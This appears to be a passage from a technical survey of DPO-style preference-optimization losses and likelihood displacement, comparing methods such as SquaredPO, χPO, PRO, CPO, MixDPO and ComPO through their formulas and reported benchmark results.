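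The table shows each method's implicit reward when $\beta=0.01$, the value used in the tests. The χPO entry leaves out a constant that cancels in the loss.

| Log-ratio | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0.05 | 1.52 | 0.0003 |
| +1 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.0037 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.01 | −0.016 | −0.027 |
| −5 | −0.05 | −0.060 | −7.42 |

Under SquaredPO, a fall of 5 nats in the rejected response's log-probability reduces the loss on a pair from 0.69 to 0.0006, even if the preferred response's log-probability hasn't changed. DPO at the same $\beta$ needs a margin of 742 nats to reach that loss. A modest change therefore removes nearly all of a pair's influence on SquaredPO training but barely reduces its influence on DPO training.

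In SquaredPO, the preferred response's implicit reward peaks at $\beta/e$, when the response has reached $e$ times its reference probability. Beyond that point the reward's slope changes sign, and the loss pushes the response's probability back down. A gain of one nat in log-probability is tiny for a response of a few dozen tokens, so the model learns from a pair almost entirely by making the rejected response less likely.

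That is an odd design for a method meant to counter displacement. The push on a response is proportional to $(1-\Delta)e^{-\Delta}$, which is 1 at the reference, 80 after the response's log-probability falls by 3 nats, and 273 after it falls by 4. If the preferred response has lost 3 nats and the rejected one 4, the downward push on the rejected response is 3.4 times as strong as the upward push on the preferred one. DPOP and DPO-Shift instead strengthen the upward push relative to the downward one. When the responses share parameters, SquaredPO's stronger downward push should make displacement worse at each step.

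Two effects counteract this. First, judging by the table, the steps soon become very small. Second, the correction is strong if training on other pairs lowers a preferred response's log-probability while the rejected response's stays the same. After a fall of 3 nats, the upward pull is about 100 times what it was at the start of training.

The loss itself doesn't rule out displacement. If the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 10 nats, the rejected response's only has to fall 0.003 nats more for the loss to be as low as in the example above. The preferred response's probability still depends on the path that training takes.

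The squared logarithm also has a serious weakness as a penalty in full RLHF, because it would do little to stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward model with text that the reference would never write. Suppose the reference model gives a gibberish response a probability of $10^{-100}$, and training raises this to one half while halving the probability of everything else. The KL divergence is then 114, but the squared penalty is only 0.24 because it weights each response by its reference probability. SquaredPO trains only on pairs and never computes this penalty, but the example makes it harder to accept the paper's claim of stronger theoretical guarantees than DPO.

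χPO behaves quite differently. The pull on each response is proportional to $1+\rho$, so once the rejected response has become much less probable, a preferred response at its reference level gets twice as much upward pull as the rejected one gets downward push. That is the same balance as in DPO-Shift with $f=0.5$. If both responses have already fallen far, χPO is practically the same as DPO.

### Four passes over the summaries

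Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit TL;DR summaries for four epochs using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with those from the model before training.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 51.8 ± 1.0 |
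| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.3 |

DPO deteriorates badly with more training and SquaredPO doesn't. But SquaredPO never scores more than one point above 50, which is what a model that had learned nothing would score, and DPO's best result, after one epoch, isn't much better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already wrote decent summaries, and training on this dataset apparently couldn't improve them much. The experiment is good evidence that SquaredPO does less damage than DPO when training goes on too long, but it provides little evidence that SquaredPO can improve a model.

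After one epoch, the team also ran MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a strong baseline. The length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers, were 29.2% for SquaredPO, 29.3% for χPO and 29.6% for DPO. The MT-Bench scores were 7.924, 7.900 and 7.925, in the same order. The three methods were practically tied at this point, the only one in training where DPO had not yet degraded.

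Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. The difference was clearest in later epochs. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Most of those under SquaredPO reversed direction quickly, with only 10.91% falling again in the second epoch. If SquaredPO worked only by halting training, more of them would probably stay put or drift, so its stronger pull on fallen responses probably matters too.

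The figure for DPO varies a lot between settings. When the team trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, 35.57% of the fallen responses kept falling through all four epochs under DPO, compared with 1.64% under SquaredPO.

All three methods used $\beta=0.01$, a standard choice for DPO. Pipano and colleagues point out that they didn't tune it for SquaredPO, which might do better in the first epoch with a tuned value. The untuned value may also have hurt DPO in later epochs. With $\beta=0.01$, DPO keeps widening the margin until it reaches hundreds of nats, and four epochs are long enough for this to do a lot of harm. At $\beta=1$, DPO would reach the same loss at a margin of 7.4 nats. A comparison with DPO at several values of $\beta$ would show how much of SquaredPO's robustness comes from its new penalty and how much comes from stopping the margin's growth sooner.

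### A penalty that DPO computes only in part

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, find that the DPO loss contains a hidden penalty. The loss stays the same when the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses shift by the same amount, a problem they call *likelihood underdetermination* and attribute to DPO computing only part of that penalty.

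For one pair, let $m$ be $\beta$ times the margin. The DPO loss then splits into two terms:

$$-\log\sigma(m)=-\frac{m}{2}-\frac12\Big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\Big]$$

Only the term $-m/2$ depends on which response was preferred. It pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with the same force at any margin. The rest penalizes any gap between the two implicit rewards. Swapping the responses doesn't change this penalty, so one can compute it for any two responses to a prompt without a preference label.

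DPO computes the penalty only for the labelled pair. Guo and colleagues prove that extending it to all possible responses removes DPO's underdetermination. If an optimum exists, the ratio of a response's probability under the model to its probability under the reference is the same value $C$ for all unseen responses, higher than $C$ for preferred responses and lower than $C$ for rejected ones.

With one pair per prompt, this means that the preferred response gains probability and the rejected one loses it. The ratios of all responses, weighted by the reference probabilities, average exactly 1, so the highest must be above 1 and the lowest below 1. The C2-DPO constraint gives the same guarantee. The drawback of both is that the preferred response gains probability however poor it is compared with the answers outside the dataset.

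### Proximalized preference optimization in practice

No one can sum over every possible response. Proximalized preference optimization (PRO) therefore treats all unseen responses to a prompt as a single *hyper response*, $H$. Its probability is 1 minus the probabilities of the labelled responses, so it takes no extra sampling. For pairwise data, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)-\frac12\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\Big[\log\sigma(\hat r_y-\hat r_H)+\log\sigma(\hat r_H-\hat r_y)\Big]$$

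where $\hat r_H$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the hyper response.

Grouping the unseen responses into one hyper response gives up control over how probability moves among them. Guo and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the total probability of these responses is fixed and nearly all of them start out extremely unlikely. But when responses are long, the hyper response holds almost all the probability before and after training, so its total would hardly change even if the model went from good answers to bad ones.

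It holds so much probability that its log-ratio is always close to zero, and Guo and colleagues set $\hat r_H=0$ in all their experiments. This leaves DPO plus a separate penalty on each implicit reward for moving away from zero. For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the implicit rewards are about +0.76 and −0.76. These sum to zero, as the logarithmic C2-DPO constraint requires, and are slightly further from zero than Cal-DPO's targets of +0.5 and −0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, they correspond to log-ratios of +7.6 and −7.6 nats.

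So PRO ends up close to the added penalties, although it comes from a different argument. The main difference is that Cal-DPO's squared terms pull harder the further a response strays, while PRO's pull levels off. Even so, in the GPT-2 run at epoch 100, PRO would push both responses up more than 30 times as hard as DPO pushes up the preferred one.

The theory explains why DPO does nothing to restore lost probability. Guo and colleagues point to forgetting as the cause of the initial loss: updates on some examples make the model worse at reproducing others. This fits Razin and colleagues' account, which is based on shared parameters. The incomplete penalty is therefore better described as a missing safeguard than as the root cause.

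### How well PRO works

When Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-sft on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose at first under DPO and then fell steadily. Under PRO it stayed positive throughout.

The PRO tests used five values of $\beta$, from 0.001 to 0.1, for every method. The table reports each method's best results, so the DPO baseline is stronger than in the SquaredPO tests. The table also includes KTO and NCA, two methods that score responses individually instead of contrasting them. PRO-P is the pairwise version of PRO, and PRO-B learns from single responses marked as good or bad.

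| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | ARC | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.69 | 4.87 | 51.54 | 2.40 |
| DPO | 18.36 | 5.52 | 61.77 | 19.22 |
| KTO | 17.39 | 5.98 | 55.38 | 25.69 |
| NCA | 17.21 | 6.03 | 58.62 | 26.43 |
| PRO-P | 20.21 | 6.06 | 61.26 | 29.02 |
| PRO-B | 20.46 | 6.06 | 59.81 | 30.13 |

PRO scores best or close to best on every benchmark except the ARC science questions, where DPO is slightly ahead. Its largest gain is on IFEval, where Cal-DPO also beat its rivals most clearly. Both methods aim for small implicit rewards of opposite sign, and they improve instruction-following by around ten points over DPO. As with Cal-DPO, some of PRO's gain may come from its finite target margin.

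A second experiment used Pythia-6.9B, which the team had first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's answers became much longer during training, and their win rate against the dataset's preferred responses dropped. PRO's answers kept roughly the same length and win rate. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, scored answers on conciseness as well as helpfulness and harmlessness, so the added length would itself have lowered DPO's win rate. KTO also got worse, and its average length grew from 113.6 to 235.6. KTO's loss doesn't depend only on the margin, so controlling the level of the probabilities may not be enough to stop answers from getting longer.

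One test removed 99% of the good responses from the binary version of this data. PRO-B's win rate fell to 5.57%, and the model produced repetitive, meaningless text. Increasing $\beta$ tenfold or a hundredfold didn't solve the problem. Increasing $\alpha$, a separate setting that controls the weight of the penalty, from 2.5 to 17.5 raised the win rate to 57.21%.

A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty's pull reach its maximum sooner, while a larger $\alpha$ raises that maximum. When most examples show the model what to avoid, the maximum can be too low to keep the model close to the reference. The result is some evidence that a stronger penalty can do something that tuning $\beta$ can't, at least with very lopsided data. It even beat the 53.37% that PRO-B had achieved with the full dataset, but the team had searched for the best $\alpha$ only with the reduced dataset.

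### Constraining the order of the pair

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* keeps the KL penalty and adds a term to the RLHF objective, because the optimal RLHF model may still assign a higher probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one. At the RLHF optimum, the log-probability margin $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w|x)-\log\pi(y_l|x)$ equals the reference model's margin plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the reward gap may be too small to reverse the order.

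Constrained preference optimization (CPO) adds $\gamma$ times the average of $\delta_\pi$ over the dataset to the objective, which rewards the model for putting the preferred response first. Taking the derivative as before gives an optimum that satisfies

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\times\text{margin}-\frac{\gamma}{q_w}-\frac{\gamma}{q_l}$$

where $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the optimum's own probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. These are unknown, so the method replaces them with the reference model's probabilities. The loss becomes

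$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\times\text{margin}-\tilde\gamma\big),\qquad \tilde\gamma=\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\frac{\gamma}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}$$

Each pair therefore needs a larger margin than in DPO, and the increase is greatest for pairs to which the reference model assigns low probability. The paper proves that if $\gamma$ is large enough, the optimum ranks the preferred response above the rejected one in every pair.

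This constraint doesn't limit displacement. The extra amount $\tilde\gamma$ stays fixed during training, so the loss still depends only on the margin, and the probabilities of both responses can fall together. For a single pair and very small steps, CPO follows the same path as DPO but goes further along it. If the preferred response is losing probability on that path, its probability ends up lower under CPO than under DPO.

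The formula also can't work as written for long responses. With probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the sum of the inverses is only 150, but the average preferred response in the GPT-2 example had a probability of $e^{-247}$, and its inverse is far too large for a single-precision number. Even with exact arithmetic, the gradient weight would stay at 1 for every pair instead of adapting. The error bound for using the reference model's probabilities in place of the optimum's requires $\gamma$ to be smaller than $\beta$ times the lowest response probability in the data. The experiments use $\gamma=0.25$, which would be a sensible size for a constant margin, the form of the method that the paper describes as most practical.

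### Is the wrong order a sign of misalignment?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* calculates that the best RLHF model would give the rejected response the higher probability in 45.5% of pairs, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and $\beta=0.1$, and takes this as proof that the problem is common. The result seems less worrying than that, because the reward gap shifts $\delta$ by only 0.2 nats on average, while the reference model's $\delta$ varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 47 nats. A response that is 50 tokens longer than its rival can easily be 50 nats less probable, whatever its quality. Which of two whole responses is more probable therefore depends mostly on length and wording, so a share near one half is about what one would expect.

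The next experiment deliberately weakened the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. The resulting models were then trained with DPO and CPO on the remaining data. The last two columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Data used to spoil the reference | Pairs with the rejected response more probable | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
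| 20% | 53.2% | 17.23 | 27.60 |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.48 | 27.35 |
| 40% | 60.1% | 15.98 | 24.34 |

CPO's lead of 8 to 12 points is large, and a method that requires a bigger margin could plausibly recover better from a poor starting point. But a smaller $\beta$ would also make DPO keep widening the margin for longer, and the table has only one DPO result for each reference model.

With the ordinary reference model, the differences are much smaller. CPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.57%, against 25.09% for DPO and 25.91% for SimPO, a popular variant that uses no reference model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, CPO scored 32.6%, DPO 28.9% and SimPO 30.0%. CPO's 90% confidence interval on Arena-Hard lies just above DPO's but overlaps SimPO's. On IFEval, CPO led DPO by 1.1 percentage points, or about six prompts.

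The results are sensitive to $\gamma$. Under a newer judge that gave higher scores overall, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.20 to 0.15 cut the length-controlled win rate from 32.56% to 26.32%. The main experiments used 0.25, which was also the best of the seven values on this benchmark, so some of CPO's small lead there may come from the choice of $\gamma$.

The paper also derives a stricter version, E-CPOC, which requires $\delta_\pi$ to exceed a minimum for every pair. Its extra margin depends on the difference between the two reference log-probabilities instead of their inverses, which avoids the numerical problem. Its loss also depends only on the margin. E-CPOC has no experimental results yet.

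## Does less displacement make a better model?

Papers that propose a remedy for displacement usually report that preferred responses keep more of their probability than under DPO and that the trained model scores higher. They tend to present the first result as the cause of the second. That causal claim needs separate evidence, because a new loss also changes how far the model drifts from the reference model, how long its answers are and how soon training slows down.

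Reducing displacement does not always make a better model. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, SquaredPO reduced displacement, but its scores after one pass over the data were no better than DPO's. The DPO-Shift setting that left preferred responses most probable produced the worst models. C2-DPO scored above DPO, but Asadi and colleagues gave no figures for how far the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses had moved.

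### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The clearest case of harm comes from Razin and colleagues, who tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They took 435 requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that a safe model should refuse, and set 15% aside for testing. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal counted as better than an answer that complied. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them, though choosing at random gave similar results.

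One pass of DPO over these pairs had the opposite of the intended effect. On the training requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on the test requests. For example, Llama declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme before training, but wrote it afterwards. The training data rewarded only refusing, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the change.

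Both models already refused most of these requests, and for more than 70% of the requests, both sampled answers were refusals. Training therefore mostly pushed each model towards one refusal and away from another, much like the single-token runs with "No" and "Never".

The team then tried three changes. The first added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss, with a weight chosen to give the highest refusal rate. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. The third replaced the model's own answers with "gold" pairs, each containing a refusal and a compliant answer written by other models and labelled by people. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses, in nats.

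| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the supervised term |

The filtered runs produced more refusals than the runs with the supervised term, even though filtering left the log-probability of preferred responses almost as low as plain DPO did, and the supervised term raised it by 20 nats or more. The probability of preferred responses therefore does not determine how often a model refuses. Training with IPO moved the log-probabilities in the same pattern.

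### What one refusal's probability leaves out

A model can phrase a refusal in thousands of ways, and its refusal rate depends on their total probability. The preferred response is only one of these refusals, and its probability is tiny before and after training. Its log-probability is also a sum over all of its tokens, although the first few usually determine whether the model refuses.

That sum can be misleading. Suppose a refusal has 30 tokens, and the model starts with its first token 80% of the time and otherwise complies. If training lowers the log-probability of each later token by 1 nat, the response's log-probability falls by 29 nats, but the model still refuses 80% of the time, though in different words. If training instead lowers the log-probability of the first token by 2 nats and raises that of each later token by 0.5, the response's log-probability rises by 12.5 nats, but the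 model refuses only 11% of the time.

The supervised term has another weakness here, because it makes a compliant answer more probable whenever both answers in a pair comply with the request. If Llama's sampled answers contained refusals at its measured rate of 74.4%, between 21% and 26% of its pairs would contain two compliant answers, and fewer than 9% would contain one compliant answer and one refusal.

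Those mixed pairs tend to have low CHES scores. Their two answers differ mainly in whether they refuse, so training on them favours refusals in general, even if the sampled refusal's exact wording becomes less likely. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers lack that contrast, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates, as training on the full dataset did.

Filtering also greatly shortens training. The full training set has about 370 pairs, so 5% is 18 or 19. At the batch size of 32, one pass over the filtered set is a single update, compared with about 12 for the full set. None of the four runs in the comparison used a random 5% of the pairs, which would help separate the effect of the choice of pairs from that of the amount of training. Less training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since refusals rose instead of merely falling less, and the shifts of 28 and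 46 nats suggest that the model had changed a lot. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

### Likelihood and quality in general chat

For ordinary requests, the evidence that preferred responses should stay probable is much weaker. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained two of Cohere's Command R models (7 and 35 billion parameters) on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC, with six settings of each. During training they tracked the average log-probability per token of held-out preferred responses. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other chat models.

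The best models gave preferred responses a moderate likelihood. A quadratic curve fit the relationship between likelihood and win probability better than a straight line, with a typical error about 24% smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model and 26% smaller for the larger one. An extra parameter always improves a fit a little, but a reduction this large suggests that the relationship is curved. Combining the highest likelihood for preferred responses with the lowest for rejected ones, as most remedies for displacement aim to do, did not give the best results either. Under DPO and IPO, very large gaps between the two likelihoods coincided with falling win probability after about 1,000 steps.

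Diversity may explain part of this. Models that gave preferred responses a lower likelihood used more varied phrases across prompts, and early in training this was associated with better answers. Higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts on the factual question sets Natural Questions and TriviaQA. So a penalty that keeps the likelihood of preferred responses from falling could help a model that answers factual questions but hurt one used for open-ended writing.

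Shi and colleagues also looked for signs that a fall in likelihood has gone too far. They measured the entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens, which is high when their probabilities are nearly equal and low when one token dominates. Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose at first because tokens from the preferred response lost some of their lead over the alternatives, then fell as other tokens came to dominate. The point where it began to fall often coincided with the peak in win probability. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell, so the model sampled unlikely tokens more often. Unlike the preferred response's log-probability, these two measures give some information about where the displaced probability goes.

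Most of these results are correlations across different losses, settings and stages of training, so likelihood might only be correlated with something else that affects quality. A more direct test added the fine-tuning loss on preferred responses to DPO, with four weights at each of three values of $\beta$. The added term barely changed performance when it barely changed the likelihood, and the models could still become worse when it raised the likelihood.

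One reason, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues raised about preference labels, is that the better of two answers may still be worse than what the model already writes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a related reason. It analyses a single gradient step and shows that DPO raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the current model. A good response can therefore lose probability because its implied chance was too high.

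### Mathematics, where few answers are correct

In mathematics, where displacement should do the most damage, the best-known experiment is by Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't. Their loss adds a likelihood term to DPO:

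$$\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred solution, and $\alpha$ was 1. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set after one round of training.

| Training | Accuracy | Log-probability of preferred solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | |
| DPO | 61.8% | fell |
| Fine-tuning on preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | fell, more clearly |
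| Fine-tuning on preferred solutions only | 65.2% | rose |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | rose |

Plain DPO raised accuracy by six points even though the correct solutions in its training data became less probable. A problem with only one right answer can still have many correct solutions, so some of the lost probability can go to solutions outside the training data. Displacement in mathematics can therefore be less harmful than the small number of correct answers would suggest.

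Keeping correct solutions probable wasn't enough either. Fine-tuning on them raised the log-probability of incorrect solutions almost as much, and accuracy reached only 65.2%. The best result needed both a high probability for correct solutions and a growing margin over incorrect ones. Further rounds of training, each on new pairs from the latest model, raised accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%.

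The 11-point gap between DPO with and without the added term is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of displacement, because the term keeps training the model to write correct solutions even after their probability has passed its starting value. A penalty like DPOP's, which is active only below the reference probability, would be a better test. In later single-run tests by Cho and colleagues, DPOP scored slightly above DPO on GSM8K, and DPO with a likelihood term scored slightly below it, so the term looks less dependable than it did from the 2024 result.

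More recent work mostly refines the explanation. According to *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), correct and incorrect solutions often share many tokens, so pushing an incorrect solution's probability towards zero can also make steps that correct solutions need less likely. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that the implicit reward of correct solutions stopped growing late in DPO training, while that of incorrect ones fell drastically. The paper concludes that ranking one solution above another is not enough for reasoning tasks. That is too strong as a general rule, given plain DPO's six-point gain on GSM8K.

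*ChainPrune* (2026) describes a harder case, where the preferred response is a shorter chain of reasoning than the rejected one. Reasoning performance declined under both DPO and SimPO, which the paper attributes to the log-probabilities of the two responses moving together. In one of its examples, both responses solve an equation by the same transformations. Such pairs resemble the two refusals in the SORRY-Bench data, because comparing the responses gives little information about what makes an answer correct.

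### Protective losses that scored below DPO

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) compared several remedies by training the same model, a version of Llama-3-8B that could already follow instructions, on UltraFeedback. The paper's own method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, starting with the largest gaps. It then uses ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

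| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| Cal-DPO | 4.56 | 7.45 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 4.25 | 8.45 |
| DPOP | 4.53 | 4.04 |
| DPO, 50% of pairs chosen by CHES | 6.16 | 11.93 |
| DPO, 90% of pairs chosen by CHES | 8.13 | 13.91 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 |

All three losses that protect the preferred response scored well below plain DPO. Filtering by CHES also lowered the scores, and the stricter filter lowered them more. This makes sense if displacement on UltraFeedback is mostly harmless, because the filter then removes useful comparisons to solve a minor problem. Computing the CHES scores also took 50 minutes, longer than the 40 minutes needed to train on the full dataset with the same hardware.

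The comparison is weaker evidence about the losses themselves. It includes no log-probabilities, so we can't tell whether each remedy reduced displacement in these runs. The settings of the rival losses are also unclear. If Cal-DPO used the same $\beta$ of 0.01 as MixDPO, its targets were +50 and −50 nats, ten times as far from the reference as with the common value of 0.1. Training every preferred response toward a gain of 50 nats could easily harm a model.

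MixDPO's lead depends heavily on which pairs it assigns to fine-tuning. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut the length-controlled win rate from 14.42% to 6.48%. Swapping the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth instead cut it to 8.72%, also below plain DPO. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored 16.6% with the Llama model, below DPO's 20.4%.

The most useful evidence on the causal question comes from a simpler baseline, fine-tuning on all of UltraFeedback's preferred responses, which directly raises their probability. This lowered the Llama model's length-controlled win rate from 3.73% to 0.27%. The same kind of training had improved accuracy in the GSM8K experiment, where the preferred responses were correct solutions, mostly from the model itself, whereas UltraFeedback's came from other models. The fine-tuning recipe may also have been too aggressive, but the contrast suggests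 that raising the preferred response's probability helps only when the response is worth imitating.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues also tested models on mathematics after training on UltraFeedback. DPO raised the Llama model's GSM8K score from 47.5 to 52.5 but lowered a Mistral model's from 38.5 to 30.5. Every GSM8K score in their table is a multiple of half a point, which is consistent with a sample of 200 problems. With a sample that small, chance alone can shift a score by several points.

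### Learning from close pairs without a gradient

Filtering discards any information in the troublesome pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a method, ComPO, that keeps using them. ComPO is *zeroth-order*, meaning it doesn't calculate the gradient of a loss. The paper extends a 2025 conference version.

ComPO first sets aside pairs whose two responses have reference log-probabilities within 3 nats of each other, and trains on the rest with DPO. For the pairs set aside, it tries small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer. A change passes only if it makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, so a change that lowers both probabilities fails. After 1,600 or more trials, ComPO adds up the changes that passed, subtracts those that failed, and keeps only the largest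 1% or so of the entries in the result. It takes a step in that direction if more than a fifth of the trials passed.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without the close pairs | The same, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.71 | 9.41 | 11.66 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.14 | 23.89 | 26.17 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.14 | 4.28 | 5.39 |
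| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.59 | 32.92 | 35.79 |

Removing the close pairs made almost no difference. ComPO then added between 1.1 and 2.9 points, using only 100 of those pairs. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, though, the score of 26.17 is the best of five runs that the paper reports elsewhere. The mean of those runs was 25.02, with a standard deviation of 0.91. Using the mean reduces the lead over DPO from 2.0 points to 0.9.

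The evidence on displacement is thin because Chen and colleagues report log-probabilities for only one pair in each of two models. In the trial they highlight, the preferred response rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected one fell from −47.410 to −47.520, as intended. But a gain of 0.033 nats is negligible next to the losses of 48 and 59 nats in the refusal experiment. ComPO may improve the models, but probably not by restoring much lost probability to preferred responses.

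### Drift, length and the judge

A method can also look better because it moves the model a more suitable distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO, IPO and SLiC can over-optimise, meaning that the training objective keeps improving while the quality of the answers declines. This happened in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, at various levels of KL divergence from the reference. When DPO over-optimises, a remedy that slows training will beat it at a late checkpoint, as SquaredPO did, even if DPO was just as good earlier. Using a larger $\beta$ or stopping earlier might bring much of the same benefit.

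ComPO's online version gives a hint of how much drift can matter. It takes smaller steps when the model's new answers have moved too far from the reference. With Gemma-3-4B-it, the ordinary version raised DPO's Arena-Hard score from 56.9% to 57.7%, and the smaller steps raised it to 63.3%. With two other models, the smaller steps added only about half a point.

In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the largest at which the loss still fell, $5\times10^{-6}$. Pang, Yuan and colleagues used a rate about seven times lower in their mathematics experiments, though with a different optimizer and a much larger model. A lower rate might have led to a smaller drop in refusals, so the 41-point fall for Llama shows how bad displacement can be but may not be typical.

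*ACPO* comes closer to isolating the effect of the preferred response's implicit reward. In its experiments, DPO, DPO-Shift and ACPO all ended with an implicit reward margin of about 27, but their preferred responses had quite different rewards. The margin therefore can't explain why ACPO scored higher than DPO. The methods still differ in how much weight they give each response during training, which could affect the answers in other ways.

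Response length is harder to rule out. Shi and colleagues found no significant linear relationship between the likelihood of preferred responses and the length of the models' answers, with correlations of −0.11 and 0.20. Length therefore probably doesn't explain their likelihood results, but they did not correct their win probabilities for it. MixDPO's raw win rate was more than twice its length-controlled one, which suggests that much of its raw advantage came from longer answers.

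The choice of judge can reverse a result. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 10.5% with ComPO and 14.4% with DPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that ComPO's answers, which were about 9% shorter, may have lowered its score. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, DPO scored 10.4% and ComPO averaged 10.8% over five runs.
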